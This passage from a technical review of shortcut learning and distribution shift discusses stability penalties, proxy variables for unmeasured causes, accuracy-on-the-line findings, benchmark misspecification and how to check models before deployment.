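| No penalty | 0.739 | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| λ = 10 | 0.745 | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| λ = 25 | 0.740 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| λ = 50 | 0.732 | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| λ = 75 | 0.726 | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| λ = 100 | 0.704 | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

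At λ = 100, the difference between the best and worst of the three versions fell from 0.296 to 0.055, but overall accuracy was 3.5 points lower than without a penalty. The small remaining difference makes the model look more stable than it was. A misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points on negative reviews but raised it by 5.1 points on positive reviews, so the two effects partly cancelled.

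Whether the penalty improves average accuracy depends on how common misleading names are. Compared with no penalty, λ = 100 lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on unchanged reviews and raised it by 9.7 points on reviews with a misleading name, so it breaks even when misleading names appear in 31% of reviews. If they appeared in only 5%, the rate at which names appeared in training, and the rest were unchanged, λ = 100 would lower average accuracy by about 3.6 points.

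When a quarter of the training reviews contained an inserted name, models trained on average loss relied on the names more, and stronger penalties helped. Setting λ = 50 raised accuracy over the three versions from 0.717 without a penalty to 0.728, and reduced the average drop in accuracy from a misleading name from 29.1 to 11.5 points. Developers can therefore use a stronger penalty when the shortcut is common in their data. Actor names may also carry real information about a film, in which case removing their influence would lower accuracy more than removing the influence of "moon" or "sun".

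### When the unstable feature stands in for something unmeasured

Causal methods restrict a model to the causes of the outcome, but some causes are usually missing from the data. A variable that isn't a cause can then be useful as a proxy, meaning an indirect measure of a missing cause. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, studied when to keep such proxies, using this example:

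- Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
- X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The data contain C₂ and X but not C₁, and C₁, C₂ and both noise terms have variance 1. The best prediction from the observed cause alone is C₂, with an expected squared error of 2. Adding X changes the best prediction to 1.5C₂ + 0.5X and lowers the error to 1.5, because X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise and so gives partial information about the missing cause. The next table shows what happens to these two fixed rules when one thing changes in a new environment.

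| Change in the new environment | Error using C₂ | Error using C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean of C₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| C₂ varies more (variance 5) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| X gets extra noise (variance 4) | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The rule restricted to the observed cause wins only when the change disturbs the proxy itself. Zuo and Wang give the exact condition for changes in C₂ or in the noise of X. If β is the coefficient of X in the fitted model, leaving X out is better when

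Var(X) − Var(C₂) > 2/β.

Here β is 0.5 and the difference between the variances is normally 2, so X becomes harmful once the variance of its extra noise exceeds 2. In practice, a laboratory test can indicate an unmeasured condition well until a hospital changes how it performs the test.

These results are evidence against using only causes, but not necessarily against penalising spread. Across the four conditions in the table, the rule with C₂ alone has a mean error of 3.0 (SD 1.7), while the rule with the proxy has a mean error of 2.0 (SD 0.5). Ranking by mean and spread would therefore keep the proxy at any λ. The observed cause is the less stable choice because its relation to Y changes when the missing cause changes.

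Zuo and Wang propose choosing the variables for each new environment. Their method fits a predictor for each candidate set of variables and finds the best set in each training environment. It then learns to predict the best set from a summary of the environment's inputs, such as their variances and correlations, so it requires only unlabelled inputs from a new environment. They report lower errors than with fixed sets of variables in simulations and on data about bicycle hire and income.

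The method needs many training environments that cover the changes that will occur in use, and sometimes the inputs alone don't show whether using X will reduce the error. If the variance of C₁ rises by 4, or X gets extra noise with a variance of 4, the variance of X rises from 3 to 7 and its covariance with C₂ stays at −1. If the variables are normally distributed, the unlabelled data therefore has the same distribution in both cases. Yet using X lowers the error from 6.0 to 2.5 in the first case and raises it from 2.0 to 2.5 in the second.

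### Familiar and new accuracy often rise together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that, for many shifts, models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on new data. If stable features always reduced average accuracy, we would expect the opposite. They trained over 3,000 models, ranging from nearest neighbours to large image networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. The points often lay close to a rising straight line after a standard transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

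The line explained 99.7% of the variation between models for a re-collected test set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.2), and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Models moved along the line, but not off it, when their size, training time or amount of training data changed. For camera traps at new locations, the line explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on other images but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

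Accuracy under such shifts is still lower than on familiar data, but the ranking of models hardly changes. Choosing the most accurate model on familiar data is then close to the best rule, and a penalty that lowers accuracy on familiar data will usually lower it in the new environment too. On the image benchmark PACS, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts (2026)* reports an average accuracy over held-out picture styles of 83.8% for average-loss training and 81.1% for invariant risk minimisation. The drop was largest on sketches, from 77.1% to 71.1%. Invariant risk minimisation has no break-even share here, because it is also less accurate in the new conditions. Fishr, a different invariance penalty, did better than both at 85.5%.

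There are important exceptions. On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new one. Accuracy at the familiar hospitals was almost no use for choosing among these models, so a second criterion could help without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked at the same data more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten networks with different seeds and for up to ten passes through the data, then compared the versions of each network separately. For nearly every network, the versions that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals did slightly worse on the new one. The pattern became obvious when they also trained classifiers to rely on different features, because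 these covered a wider range of accuracy. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together.

They found falling patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets. They argue that earlier studies compared models too similar to reveal a trade-off. They distinguish five patterns, and the last column of the table adds what each may mean for ranking candidates.

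| Familiar accuracy against new accuracy | Likely explanation | Consequence for ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | Use the average |
| Vertical line | Many features fit the familiar data equally well | A second criterion costs nothing |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Shift too severe for any of the models | Neither rule helps |
| No clear trend | Training data leave the choice of features open | Familiar accuracy is a poor guide |
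| Falling line | Features that help on familiar data mislead on new data | Accept some loss of average accuracy |

When networks memorise wrong labels, accuracy in new environments can also fall as accuracy in familiar ones rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 image networks on satellite photographs in which region was a shortcut to the label. Familiar and new accuracy rose together when the labels were clean, but moved in opposite directions when half the examples had noisy labels and the networks had memorised them. Early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller size kept some networks from memorising the noise, and in those the relation was positive again, though weaker. In a simpler linear experiment with noisy labels, adding data raised familiar accuracy and lowered new accuracy. Cleaning the labels or stopping training earlier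 may therefore reduce the conflict between the two accuracies before developers consider a penalty.

### Whether the usual benchmarks can test for shortcuts

A rising line is reassuring only if the new data contain the kind of change that makes a shortcut fail. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that the rising line disappears when those conditions hold. Related work, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse or become much weaker in the new data. Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues examined still showed the line, so they consider these datasets unsuitable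 for testing robustness to shortcuts.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work, describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If patients in a second hospital have tubes just as often, the model will do well there too, and testing it there will not reveal that it misses untreated patients.

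This weakens one reading of the DomainBed results. Average-loss training can match every other method on datasets where shortcuts keep working, but that is little evidence of how it compares on datasets where they fail. It is still a sound choice if a developer expects shifts like those in DomainBed, whether or not those datasets can test for shortcuts. The disagreement is about how often shortcuts fail in practice, which can't be measured with benchmarks chosen because shortcuts fail in them.

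A later study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that failures are more common than overall accuracy implies. It searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which higher accuracy in familiar environments went with lower accuracy in new ones. Some groups made up more than half of their test set. Because the study looked specifically for such groups, their size shows how much an average can hide, not how often a new user would meet the problem. The examples within a group had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

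Evidence from medicine suggests that existing methods help only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings (2021)* compared methods on clinical data with artificial shortcuts. The methods improved significantly on average-loss training only when the shortcut was extremely strong in training and then reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the shortcut. The text experiments show larger gains, but they also used strong shortcuts that reversed completely, and their penalty weight was chosen on reversed data.

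### Telling the cases apart before deployment

A stability penalty is most likely to be worth the loss in average accuracy when a strong shortcut may reverse or become nearly useless, the shortcut already varies across the selection environments, and the remaining features predict reasonably well. Average accuracy is the better guide when the main change is in the mix or style of inputs, when proxies keep working, or when stable features already determine most decisions. Zaveri found no reliable gain from a stability rule in settings of this second kind, where the candidates probably relied on similar features.

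Unlabelled data from the new environment can help predict a model's accuracy there, but it helps least when there is a strong shortcut. *Agreement-on-the-Line (2022)* predicts accuracy under shift from how often pairs of models give the same answer, and links this to whether models' accuracies in the old and new environments fall on a line. But models that share a shortcut will agree even when it misleads them all. *ODP-Bench (2025)* tested several ways of predicting accuracy under shift and found that they failed when a strong shortcut distinguished the groups of examples. On PACS, where the groups had no such shortcut, the predictions ranked accuracy fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79.

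Knowing how much a shortcut has changed may be more useful for predicting accuracy on new data than another measure of accuracy on familiar data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit (2026)* studied shifts in the relation between a text's source and its label. Across five seeds, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not predict worst-group accuracy on new data, but the size of the shift predicted it well. A hospital could estimate the size of such a shift from how often each of its clinics sees a disease, which it may know without having labelled every record.

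Old records can serve the same purpose if they include a time when the suspected relation changed. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when designing benchmarks. Within one hospital, a change of scanner or a new rule for ordering tests could be such an intervention. Developers can compare candidates on data from before and after the change. They can also include checkpoints from different stages of training, which may show a trade-off that the final models do not. If the suspected shortcut is easy to edit, as actors' names are, developers can create the change themselves.

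Developers get the most direct evidence by using a small labelled sample from the new environment to compare the candidate with the best average accuracy against the one chosen with a penalty. Suppose that in 30% of cases one candidate is right and the other is wrong. Detecting a 20-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability at the 5% significance level then takes about 50 labelled cases, while detecting a 5-point difference takes about 930. A small sample is therefore enough to detect a failure like those in the reversed tests, but usually not to measure the few points by which a penalty lowers accuracy when no such failure occurs.
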